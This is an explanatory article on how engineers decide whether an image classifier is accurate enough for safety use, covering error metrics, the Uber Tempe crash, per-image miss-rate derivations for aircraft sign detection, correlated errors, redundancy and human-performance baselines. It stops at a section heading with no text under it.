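# Deciding whether an image classifier is accurate enough for safety use

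## What is being decided, and the terms needed

An image classifier is a computer model, trained on labelled examples, that assigns an image or part of an image to a class such as "pedestrian", "stop sign" or "tumour". Engineers build such models into automatic brakes for cars, steering aids for taxiing aircraft and cancer screening for hospitals. All of these models make mistakes, so before one goes into service, somebody has to decide whether it makes few enough mistakes of each kind for its job.

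Accuracy is the share of images a model classifies correctly. It is not enough to decide whether a classifier is safe, because it does not show which images the model gets wrong or how the errors are spread over time. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images show a pedestrian. A model that labels every image "no pedestrian" is 99% accurate but misses all ten. Now suppose a camera model can tell the two kinds of image apart and is also 99% accurate. At 10 frames a second, it misclassifies 360 of 36,000 frames an hour. If those errors are isolated, the braking software can override each one using the correct frames before and after it. If they are consecutive, the car drives for 36 seconds on wrong information.

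### Four outcomes and the figures derived from them

A yes/no classifier can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Here is an invented result for a more useful model on the same 1,000 images:

| | Model reports a pedestrian | Model reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present (10 images) | 8 correct detections (true positives) | 2 misses (false negatives) |
| No pedestrian (990 images) | 20 false alarms (false positives) | 970 correct rejections (true negatives) |

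All the basic measures come from these four counts:

- Accuracy is everything right over everything tested: (8 + 970) / 1,000 = 97.8%.
- Miss rate is misses over real pedestrians: 2 / 10 = 20%.
- Recall is one minus the miss rate: 8 / 10 = 80%.
- Precision is correct detections over all reports: 8 / 28, or about 29%.
- False alarms per image are 20 / 1,000 = 0.02, which at 10 frames a second makes 720 an hour.

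This model finds eight people out of ten but has a lower accuracy than the one that finds nobody, because the 990 empty images affect accuracy far more than the ten with people in them. Miss rate and recall avoid this problem, since they use only the top row of the table. Precision, however, depends on how many of the test images show a pedestrian. If half of them did, the same model with the same error rates would have a precision of about 98% instead of 29%. Precision measured on a test set with many pedestrians is therefore a poor guide to precision on a mostly empty road.

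All of these figures count every miss equally, regardless of how dangerous it is. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car moving at 30 km/h that fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. Common metrics count that miss the same as failing to detect a pedestrian directly in front of the car.

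### Detectors, cut-offs and thresholds

Most driving systems need a detector, a model that both classifies objects and marks where they are, usually with a box. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) split the task into finding the boxes and labelling their contents. A detector may fail at either, by overlooking a stop sign, putting a real sign in the wrong place, or reading a 30 mph sign as 60. Testers usually judge whether a box is correct by its intersection over union, which is the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Two 10-by-10 boxes, one shifted sideways by 2, share 80 units out of 120 and score 0.67. Testers describe detectors by miss rate and false alarms per image rather than by accuracy, because accuracy depends on a count of correct rejections, and there is no natural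 way to count the places in an image where there is no pedestrian.

A detector attaches a confidence score to each box, and the software acts only on boxes that score above a chosen value, the score cut-off. With a lower cut-off, the software finds more pedestrians but also raises more false alarms. In the invented example, lowering the cut-off might reduce the misses from 2 to 1 and increase the false alarms from 20 to 60, with no change to the model. Engineers cannot choose the cut-off from the scores alone. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, warn that engineers cannot read the usual scores as the probability that a prediction is correct.

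The acceptance threshold, unlike the cut-off, is the measured performance that a model must reach before anyone may use it. If the threshold were only "miss rate at most 10%", lowering the cut-off would make the invented model pass even though its false alarms tripled. The thresholds must therefore limit both errors at one fixed cut-off. Paterson and colleagues do this in a worked example for stop signs. Their detector must find a sign correctly in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres on the vehicle's planned path, and the probability of reporting a sign that does not exist must stay below 1% in each frame. At 10 frames a second, the second limit still permits almost 360 false reports an hour, which makes sense only because a later component combines many frames before the car acts. The first step in the decision is to derive numbers like these from a safety target, which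 is the highest tolerable probability of a dangerous failure of the whole system.

### What the test covers and what the argument contains

Every threshold applies only within a stated operating domain, which standards call the operational design domain. It consists of the places, weather, light and speeds in which the system may run. A miss rate measured on dry roads by day is no evidence of the miss rate in rain at night.

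The images for building and testing a model fall into three sets. Developers train and tune the model on development data. They try out successive versions on internal test data, and the results tell them which version to keep. Verification data stay out of their hands until they have declared a model fit for release. (Usage varies: Abrecht and colleagues apply "development data" to training and test images together.)

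The third set is needed because the best score among several versions of a model tends to overstate that version's accuracy. If twenty versions all have a true miss rate of 10%, and each is tested on 100 pedestrians with independent errors, the best of them will more often than not show a miss rate of 5% or less by luck. Developers who report that figure overestimate their model without being dishonest. Willers and colleagues list the repeated use of test data among their safety concerns. Images can also leak between sets when near-identical frames from one video end up in both. Cityscapes, a public collection of street scenes, guards against this by assigning each city to a single set.

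Paterson and colleagues add that verification data should be weighted towards hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The miss rate on such a set is a stress-test result and should not be used to predict the miss rate on an average drive.

A model can score well by relying on a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the collected images but not reliably in use, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray. Developers look for signs of shortcuts in heatmaps, also called saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the output.

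All this evidence goes into a safety case, which *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A safety case breaks a top claim into smaller claims until each one rests on something a reader can inspect, such as a test result or a data log. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applied the AMLAS method to an emergency brake for pedestrians that runs only in a simulator, under deliberately minimal conditions, and the evidence still came to 34 separate items.

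### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself, with a human operator at the wheel, when it struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's data. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

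| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, from here on) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
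| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The sensors detected her from about 350 feet away, and the system tracked her until the collision. The system would have passed a test that measured only whether it detected an object.

The damage came from how the software used the labels. It predicted an object's path from the goal assigned to its class and from its tracking history, meaning its earlier positions. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along the lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as standing still. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the history, leaving only the current position, which gives no direction of travel. The prediction then depended on the class alone, and none of the classes the software had assigned to her implied walking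 across the road. The software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk, but only for an object that it kept classifying as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was on a collision course. Uber's design capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and the rate at which it could increase at 5 m/s³, so braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach its permitted maximum. Under these caps, stopping from the car's speed takes roughly 42 metres (ignoring any delay in the system). The car still had nearly 50 metres at 2.6 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction even then might have allowed it to stop in time.

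The system did not brake hard at 1.2 seconds either. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency manoeuvre because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. After the pause, if the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, the software would only sound an alert and begin to slow the car gently. This design reduced false alarms but delayed reactions to real hazards, and it relied on the operator to intervene. She was looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing factors.

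Uber later changed the software so that an object kept its history when its label changed. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the sensor data through a newer version and reported that it would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This result comes from Uber's own simulation, and it does not isolate the effect of keeping the history because the new version included other changes.

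### Who answers for what, and in what order

A properly run decision involves four parties. The model developer is responsible for how the team trained the model, which version it chose and why, and whether that version meets the thresholds on internal test data. The safety engineer is responsible for working out what happens to the vehicle or patient when the model misses something, setting requirements to limit the harm, and assembling the safety case. An independent assessor, who had no hand in building the model, is responsible for judging whether the verification test was fair and the safety argument holds. The regulator is responsible for the rules on what a company must show before it may use the system in public, and what happens if it cannot.

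In Tempe, the hazard of people crossing away from crosswalks was known, but Uber had not adequately managed it. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber's test unit had no standalone safety division and no formal safety plan. Uber's vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks. There was also little outside oversight. Arizona required no application for such tests. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator, invited developers to submit safety self-assessments, but these were voluntary and did not need its approval. The NTSB later recommended binding requirements for anyone testing, or intending to test, a developmental driving system. NHTSA (2020) restated this recommendation in its reply.

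The decision itself runs in this order:

1. Set the accuracy the system needs, for a stated operating domain.
2. Test whether the model has it, on verification data, condition by condition as well as overall.
3. Check with heatmaps what the model responds to.
4. Retrain if it falls short, and compare the new model with the old one.
5. Accept or refuse the model, and record the reasons in the safety case.

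In practice, teams go through these steps more than once. If the classifier fails in fog at step 2, the developers may collect more foggy images, or the safety engineer may return to step 1 and ask whether the system should run in fog at all.

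## Working out the accuracy the system needs

A safety target applies to the whole system, but a model developer needs to know how often the model may miss an object in a single image. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives this per-image figure from the safety target of an aircraft system, and believes that nobody had done so systematically before. The derivation is short enough to check by hand. Its result depends largely on the assumption that the model's errors on successive images are independent.

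The system uses a forward-facing camera to detect "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis, and alerts the crew when the aircraft comes near one. Pai took the design and most of the figures from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) and corrected parts of its analysis.

### The model's share of the safety target

Aviation engineers begin with a hazard assessment, in which they list the ways a function can fail and rate the worst credible effect of each. The rating determines how probable that failure is allowed to be. Here the rating is "minor" because the pilots remain responsible for seeing the signs, and the alert only helps if they are distracted. A minor failure causes a slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort for passengers or slightly more work for the crew. Regulatory guidance allows one such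 failure per 1,000 flight hours.

The engineers then divide up the permitted probability with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the component failures that could cause it. The crew might get no alert because a computer breaks down, the cockpit warning system malfunctions or the model misses the sign. The model's share is 4 in 10,000 per flight, which is a tenth of the total for the four-hour flight that the analysis assumes. An average flight passes two No Entry signs, which leaves 2 in 10,000 for each. Pai states this as a limit per taxi operation.

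Giving a trained model a failure probability departs from aviation practice. Hardware fails at random, but software makes the same error every time it gets the same input, so aviation standards prescribe how rigorously developers must work on software and set no failure rate for it. A trained network is also deterministic, but Pai argues that the images it receives vary by chance, so its failure probability is the share of images in service that it gets wrong. This figure applies only to one mix of images and changes if the aircraft starts to use an airport with more fog.

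### From one approach to one image

The next question is how many images the model gets before it is too late to stop. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres a second, and the model must be able to detect a sign from 85 metres. The pilot needs 3 seconds to react, during which the aircraft covers 46 metres. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 20 metres. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The analysis allows 12 images for this window, or about ten a second.

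The software confirms a sign when the model detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore misses a sign when the model fails on 7 or more. If every image has the same miss probability p, and a miss on one image does not make a miss on the next any more likely, the number of misses follows the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses:

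P(sign missed) = sum, for i from 7 to 12, of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images fail. For i = 7 it is 792. At p = 0.1, the term for seven misses is 0.0000468, the term for eight is 0.0000032, and the others are negligible. The total is about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the target. The total reaches 2 in 10,000 at p = 0.124, so this is the highest acceptable miss rate. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 misses per image in testing, which allows for a true miss rate somewhat worse than the measured one. However, by his own bound, a developer needs more than 26,000 independent images to be confident that the true rate exceeds the measured one by no more than half the difference between 0.1 and 0.124.

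The ceiling depends heavily on the confirmation rule. By the same formula, it rises to about 0.17 if the software needs only five detections and falls to about 0.08 if it needs seven. (Pai, who solves the formula with a graph, gets slightly higher values for both.) Requiring fewer detections makes it easier to confirm false signs as well as real ones, so five is not simply better than six.

The choice of formula also affects the limit. The 2024 assessment by Dmitriev and colleagues used the Poisson distribution and arrived at a maximum miss rate of 0.19 with five detections. The Poisson distribution approximates the binomial when each event is rare, but misses at that rate are not rare. Under the binomial formula, a system with those settings would miss about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the target.

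One of Pai's further requirements does not fit the others. He limits the share of misses in a set of 12 images to 0.187, which is the expected share plus one standard deviation. Taken literally, this allows at most two misses per set. A model with an independent 10% probability of missing each image would exceed that limit in 11% of approaches, even though the confirmation rule still works with as many as six misses.

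### When errors occur together

The 12 images show the same sign within 1.2 seconds, in the same light and from nearly the same angle. If low sun hides the sign in one image, it probably hides the sign in the next. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) criticizes standard tracking software for treating detections as independent over time, although detections at nearby moments are highly correlated.

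Suppose the model still misses 10% of images, but misses them in blocks. The binomial formula then applies to the blocks:

| Images that fail together | Probability of missing the sign | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent errors) | 0.00005 | a quarter |
| 2 | 0.0013 | 6 times |
| 4 | 0.028 | 140 times |
| 12 (the whole approach) | 0.1 | 500 times |

In the last row, the model detects the sign in every image on nine approaches out of ten and in no image on the tenth. Its miss rate per image is 0.1, as required, but the probability of missing the sign on an approach is also 0.1. The confirmation rule has no effect because each approach contains either all hits or all misses.

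Much less extreme errors can also break the target. Suppose the model misses the sign in every image from one approach in 1,000, perhaps because the sign is dirty, and its other errors are independent. Those approaches account for only 1% of all missed images, so they barely change the average miss rate, but the system would miss about five times as many signs as the target allows.

Some errors do behave as the formula requires. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) covers cases where a detector finds an object in one frame, misses it in the next and finds it again in the one after. A rule that requires 6 detections in 12 easily tolerates isolated misses like these. But an engineer cannot tell from the miss rate alone what proportion of the misses are isolated.

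### Does the requirement guarantee the target?

Pai concedes that the images are correlated, so the independence condition does not hold. He replies that the binomial formula may be used only to set the requirements, not to verify them, and that testers must check the model on real, correlated data. He also claims that the requirements meet the safety target "by construction", because he derived them from it mathematically, and that any model verified to satisfy them will meet the target too.

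The advice on testing is sound. The claim about construction holds only because the target is itself the first of Pai's ten requirements. It requires the model to fail to detect a sign in fewer than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. A model that passes a proper test of this requirement meets the target however its errors are distributed, but the per-image figure adds nothing to that guarantee. If a model passes only the per-image test, it may fail 500 times as often as the target allows.

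A low enough per-image miss rate would guarantee the target for any pattern of errors. In the worst pattern, every failed approach contains exactly seven misses, the fewest that make an approach fail. With an average of 1.2 misses per approach, 17% of approaches could then fail, which is even worse than the last row of the table. To keep failures below 2 in 10,000 under this pattern, the model would have to miss no more than about 1 image in 8,600. None of the ten requirements sets a limit this strict.

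A system can also be safe without meeting the limit of 0.1. A model that always misses the sign in the first six images, when the sign is still far away, and always detects it in the last six would miss it in half of all images but still detect every sign.

Pai also points out that random errors lie between the best systematic behaviour, in which the model is always right, and the worst, in which it is always wrong. This does not support his case, because if random errors only just meet the target, systematic errors that are worse than random will miss it. The figure of 0.1 is best treated as a design goal that helps developers decide early on whether a model is worth taking further. The acceptance threshold should apply to whole approaches, and testing it takes thousands of separate approaches, which are much harder to collect than thousands of images.

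Research on automated cars states the problem more generally. *The missing link* (2021) argues that a hazard arises from a sequence of errors, but the model makes its errors frame by frame, so a safety case needs a "linking expression" that bounds the probability of the dangerous sequence in terms of the frame-level errors. The expression can differ between conditions. Pai's binomial formula is one such expression, and fog or glare would need a different one.

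*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which a car approaches another that has stopped. The tracking software drops the stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. If misses were independent and occurred on 10% of frames, the probability of fourteen in a row would be 1 in 100 trillion. That number is worthless as an estimate of the risk, because almost all of the danger comes from conditions that make the detector fail on many frames in a row. Simulated driving in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) also showed that the timing of misses matters. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75% and then levelled off, but even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short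 enough.

### Starting from the braking distance

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, set their requirements without a failure probability. They start from what a self-driving car must do, which is to stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is on it, and ask what the camera must deliver for that to happen. The car travels at up to 60 km/h and its camera takes 30 images a second. They arrive at three figures:

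- At 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians who are on it or within a metre of it.
- The detector must not miss a pedestrian in more than 1 frame in 5.
- The position must be correct to within 50 centimetres.

The first figure comes from the braking distance. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that comfortable braking on a damp road slows a car by roughly 20 km/h every second, and conclude that a car at 60 km/h needs around 50 metres to stop. At that rate, the car takes 3 seconds to stop and averages 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres a second, while braking, so it needs only about 25 metres. It would cover 50 metres in 3 seconds if it didn't slow down, so they may have forgotten to halve the distance.

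If the braking rate is right, the mistake is on the safe side, because the car has another 25 metres, or 1.5 seconds, for processing and delays. But the braking rate is doubtful. It equals 5.6 m/s², and Uber's test vehicle in Tempe capped its automatic braking at 7 m/s². Braking at half the stated rate would indeed take 50 metres, so the requirement may be about right. But the reasoning given for it does not support it, and an engineer who applied that reasoning to another speed would get another wrong answer.

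An error of 25 metres can change whether a model passes, because distant pedestrians are small in the image and harder to detect. Gauerhof and colleagues tested a detector on a public collection of street videos and reported its log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate over a range of score cut-offs. The rate was about 8% for unobstructed pedestrians 100 to 200 pixels tall and about 47% for those 50 to 75 pixels tall. Most of the pedestrians in the collection were much closer to the car than 50 metres, so the test did not show whether the detector met the distance requirement.

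The limit of 1 missed frame in 5 was set because the car's computer may lack the power to find every object in every frame, and because the software that receives the detections ignores changes that last a single frame. This reasoning supports a limit on consecutive misses, but the requirement does not clearly state one. If the limit is an average, it permits 18 misses in 3 seconds of video. If these were consecutive, the car would fail to detect the pedestrian for 0.6 seconds and travel 10 metres in that time at full speed.

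A better reading is that no five successive frames may contain more than one miss. This rules out two misses in a row, and it needs no assumption about independence because it applies to the sequence itself. The rule is much stricter than it looks, since a model that misses 10% of frames independently, as Pai's requirement permits, would break it in 8% of sets of five successive frames. Gauerhof and colleagues did not test their limit in either form because they lacked the software to track detections through a video.

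Pai's figure can be traced to a safety target, but it assumes that errors are independent. The pedestrian requirements, if written carefully, can account for runs of misses, but they aren't linked to a probability of hitting someone. An engineer could combine the two approaches by using the vehicle's dynamics to work out how many misses in a row would be dangerous, then using the safety target to limit how often such a run may occur.

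### Choosing the score cut-off

Neither study sets a limit on false alarms. Gauerhof and colleagues mention unnecessary stops but exclude them, while Pai leaves false detections to future work and admits that his requirements are too optimistic because of this omission. A developer could therefore meet the miss rates in either study just by lowering the score cut-off.

The following figures for the No Entry system are invented. The last two columns use the binomial formula and assume that errors are independent. The software raises a false alert when the classifier reports a sign that isn't there in at least 6 of a set of 12 images. At ten images a second, an hour of taxiing produces 3,000 sets.

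| Score cut-off | Misses per image | False detections per image | Signs missed | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 15% | 2% | 6.7 in 10,000 | 1 in 6,000 hours |
| 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 0.5 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 hours |
| 0.3 | 5% | 10% | 0.005 in 10,000 | 1.6 an hour |

An engineer who looked only at misses would choose 0.3, and crews would get a false alert about every 37 minutes. They would probably learn to ignore the alerts, and then even a low miss rate would protect nobody. If the engineer also allows at most one false alert per 1,000 hours of taxiing, none of the three cut-offs passes, because 0.7 misses too often and the other two give too many false alerts. A value between 0.5 and 0.7 might pass both tests. If none does, the developers have to improve the model or the safety engineer has to change the system around it. Changing the system carries its own risks, as Uber's one-second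 braking pause showed.

The order in which engineers apply the two limits affects the result. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) built an earlier system for reading airport signs and chose a cut-off of 95% because it gave the average precision they required and the highest recall available at that precision. They therefore applied the limit on false alarms first. For a system meant to catch signs that pilots overlook, it makes more sense to fix the recall that the safety target requires and then choose the cut-off that achieves it with the fewest false alarms. Either way, the engineer should choose the cut-off before the final test and keep it. An average over many cut-offs, like the one in the pedestrian study, does not show how many people the detector misses at the cut-off the car will use.

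### What a second detector changes

In Pai's system, one camera feeds one model, so there is no alert if either fails. Adding a second detector lowers the accuracy each one needs, provided the software accepts a sign that either detector confirms. If their errors are independent, the probability that both miss a sign is the product of their separate miss probabilities. Each detector can then miss up to about 1.4% of signs. By the binomial formula, this means each can miss about a quarter of its images, twice the limit for a single detector.

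*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) takes this reasoning much further for driverless freight trains. The target is at most one undetected obstacle in 10 million hours. The paper assumes that an obstacle, or an image too poor to use, turns up twice a day. Each detection module has two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles, the module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of them. That gives about 1.3 failures in 10,000 hours (the paper prints a figure half as large), which is far too many. If the train has three modules and brakes unless all three report a clear track, the rate falls to 3.4 in 10 billion hours, well within the target.

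Working backwards from their target shows how strongly the number of channels affects the threshold for each:

| Independent channels | Highest permitted miss rate per channel |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 830,000 |
| 2 | about 1 in 900 |
| 6 | about 1 in 10 |

Ordinary detectors could meet the last figure, but no realistic test could show that a single camera model meets the first. The improvement depends entirely on the channels failing independently. If something in the scene makes all six miss the obstacle in just 1 encounter in 1,000, the train fails to detect obstacles more than 800 times as often as the target allows. Adding a seventh channel with the same weakness would not help.

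Gleirscher and colleagues recognise that fog, snow and sandstorms affect every camera at once. They expect at least one channel to detect that its images are unusable and stop the train. For the remaining errors, they propose comparing which pixels each channel relied on and applying a statistical test for dependence. This test could miss shared failures, because two channels may rely on different parts of an image and still both fail on a dark object at long range. A direct test would compare how often both channels miss the same obstacle with the product of their separate miss rates.

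The rule for combining the channels matters as much as their number. The train brakes if any of the six reports an obstacle, which reduces misses but adds false alarms. If each channel raised a false alarm in 1% of cases, independently, the train would brake unnecessarily in almost 6% of cases. In the airport-sign reader that Dmitriev and colleagues built in 2023, two different networks process the same scene, and a monitor blocks the output if they give different sign types or positions too far apart. This reduces wrong reports but adds misses. If each network missed 4% of signs, independently, the pair would fail to report nearly 8%. To keep misses within a given limit, a safety engineer therefore has to set a stricter limit for each of the two networks than for a single network.

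### What a human operator changes

A human operator affects the required accuracy mainly through the severity rating. Dmitriev and colleagues describe three versions of their sign reader. The first only shows signs to the pilot, and its failures count as minor. The second warns the crew or brakes automatically when the aircraft is about to cross a line without permission, and it needs more rigorous development. The third feeds its readings to an aircraft that taxis by itself, and it needs the most rigorous development. The network's task is much the same in each version, but the consequences of a miss grow as the pilot does less. Pai's system can also brake automatically, and the low severity rating he gives it depends partly on his leaving that function out of the analysis.

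If the pilot's role shrank and the target became 100 times stricter, the binomial formula would lower the maximum per-image failure rate only from 0.124 to about 0.06. The change is small, again because of the assumption that images fail independently, since seven images would have to fail before the system missed a sign. If all the images from an approach failed together, the permitted miss rate would have to fall by a factor of 100, from 2 in 10,000 to 2 in a million.

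An engineer must also avoid counting the operator's protection twice. The minor rating already assumes that pilots usually see the signs for themselves, so multiplying the model's failure probability by the pilot's would count that protection again. It would also treat their errors as independent, although fog can cause both to miss the same sign. The rating also assumes that the pilots keep looking. If they come to rely on the alert and watch less closely, a sign the model misses becomes more dangerous, and the engineer has to return to the hazard assessment and derive a stricter requirement.

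## Where acceptance thresholds come from in practice

Pai could derive a miss rate because his system had a safety target, one camera and a simple confirmation rule. Teams that build perception software for cars seldom describe such an orderly process. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people in seven groups, including product owners, system architects, data scientists and a safety engineer, from five companies in the Swedish car industry. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) uses the same interviews and describes the companies as three carmakers, a supplier and a firm that labels images, so the two papers are one body of evidence.

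### What perception teams report

The 19 participants did not disclose their companies' target figures, for confidentiality reasons, but they talked about how hard it is to choose one. One participant asked whether recognising 99% of objects would be good enough, and whether 100% recall would be acceptable with 50% precision. The answer to the second question depends on what the car does with a detection. At 50% precision, half of all detections would be false. That would be intolerable if each one triggered hard braking, but might be harmless if another sensor had to confirm them first.

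Some participants do work downwards from a safety goal. One gave the example of a car that may collide with an object no more than once in a billion hours, a limit that engineers then divide among the parts of the system. Another could work out roughly how accurate a function had to be, but not how precise the image labels had to be to achieve it. The developers had to translate one into the other, and information was lost in the process. A third thought the classical method could not capture the behaviour of a self-driving car, and expected to start with rough requirements and find out through road tests how the car should behave.

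Learning from tests is sensible, but a threshold chosen after the results are in tends to be close to what the model already achieves, so passing it proves very little. By contrast, two participants told Habibullah and colleagues that clients sometimes send precise requirements that turn out to be impossible to meet with the images the clients supply.

Recall also depends on the mix of images in the test. Suppose a model detects 98% of pedestrians by day and 80% at night. If a tenth of the pedestrians in the test appear at night, its recall is 96.2% and it passes a 95% threshold. If half of them do, its recall is 89% and it fails. Heyn and colleagues found that the companies struggled to specify the mix because they had no common measure of how varied a set of images is.

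Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten people, mostly from the car and telecommunications industries. Five said the safety standards their companies use give no suitable guidance for machine learning. One pointed to ISO 26262, the main standard on failures in vehicle electronics. Like its aviation counterparts, it sets no failure rate for software. Another interviewee asked what score a model needs to ensure a correct classification. The question was about software that monitors the model on the road, so it concerns the score cut-off more than the acceptance threshold, but the interviewee's team had no basis for choosing either.

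The most recent of these studies suggests that thresholds also go out of date. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. They use "requirements debt" to mean requirements that have become incomplete, inconsistent or obsolete and have not been corrected. They conclude that companies retrain models and replace sensors faster than they revise the written acceptance criteria, so a team may test a new model against a threshold meant for an older one. This is plausible, but the published quotations include no specific case of an outdated threshold.

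Two quoted engineers describe different ways of judging accuracy. One engineer's team calculates accuracy in every scenario and takes the worst result. The other engineer accepts a decline in one area if a more important improvement elsewhere justifies it. These rules can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the threshold is 85% recall, and a retrained model improves from 97% to 99% by day but drops from 85% to 83% in fog. The first team would reject the model, but the second engineer might accept it, depending on how much recall in fog matters.

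### Human performance

If a company has not derived a threshold, the most natural one to use is human performance. Salay and Czarnecki (2022) argue in *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* that a model should be acceptable if it performs at least as well at perception as a mature, unimpaired person, because society already assumes that such a person sees well enough to drive safely.

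Salay and Czarnecki split "as well as a human" into three requirements: the model must handle both typical and unusual objects, support both quick and slow decisions, and cope with poor viewing conditions. An overall average can hide a failure in any of these. For example, among 10,000 ordinary pedestrians and 100 unusual ones, such as people in costume, drivers who miss 1% of the ordinary ones and 5% of the unusual ones miss 105 in total. A model that misses 0.5% of the ordinary ones and half of the unusual ones misses only 100, so it beats the drivers overall. One of the Swedish participants had the same worry, saying that human drivers are very good at rare situations and neural networks are not.

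Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turned the human baseline into a test that a computer can run. Their principle is that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the model's decision either. The method has three steps:

1. Measure people. About 2,000 online participants saw photographs for 200 milliseconds each and said whether they showed a car. Some photographs were originals, and others had one of eight changes, such as blur, frost, noise or altered brightness.
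2. Find the limit of human tolerance. Each changed image gets a visual-change score of 1 − VIF. VIF, or visual information fidelity, is a measure of perceived image quality that equals 1 for a perfect copy. (The score is 0 if people cannot see the change or if it improves the image.) The limit is the score at which people's accuracy falls significantly below their accuracy on the originals. It was 0.84 for frost and 0.48 for random colour changes.
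3. Test the model within that limit. It must be at least as accurate on the changed images as on the originals. A companion requirement checks whether the model keeps giving the same answer, which needs no correct labels.

None of the 13 published models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, partly because the statistical rule was strict. To pass, a model's drop in accuracy from the original images to noisy ones, plus 1.645 standard deviations, had to be zero or less. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, was 99.53% accurate on the originals and 99.08% accurate on noisy images, a drop of 0.45 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.61 points. With that standard deviation, it needed to be about 1 point *more* accurate on noisy images than on the originals, but its accuracy on the originals was already within half a point of 100%. Some models for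 small, low-resolution images did much worse, with drops of up to 8 points.

The method also doesn't set a minimum accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, a model that classifies only one image in three correctly meets the accuracy requirement because its accuracy is the same before and after the images are altered. The human data show how much frost or blur a model should tolerate, but someone still has to decide how often it may be wrong.

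The limits also don't carry over easily from one setting to another. For frost, the limit fell from 0.84 to 0.61 when Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with low-resolution images, and they warn against reusing a limit for a different kind of image. The limit depends on the number of participants too, since a larger experiment can detect a smaller loss of human accuracy. A driver watches a moving scene for much longer than 200 milliseconds, so the test may be easier for the model to pass than a real comparison with drivers would be.

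People can easily claim a human baseline without measuring one. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example in which a detector must be no worse than a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog. The evidence is that the detector keeps a mean average precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. (Mean average precision combines precision and recall over many score cut-offs.) This result is useful, but it doesn't compare the detector with drivers, which would require testing how well people spot signs in the same haze.

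### Earlier products, published figures and users' opinions

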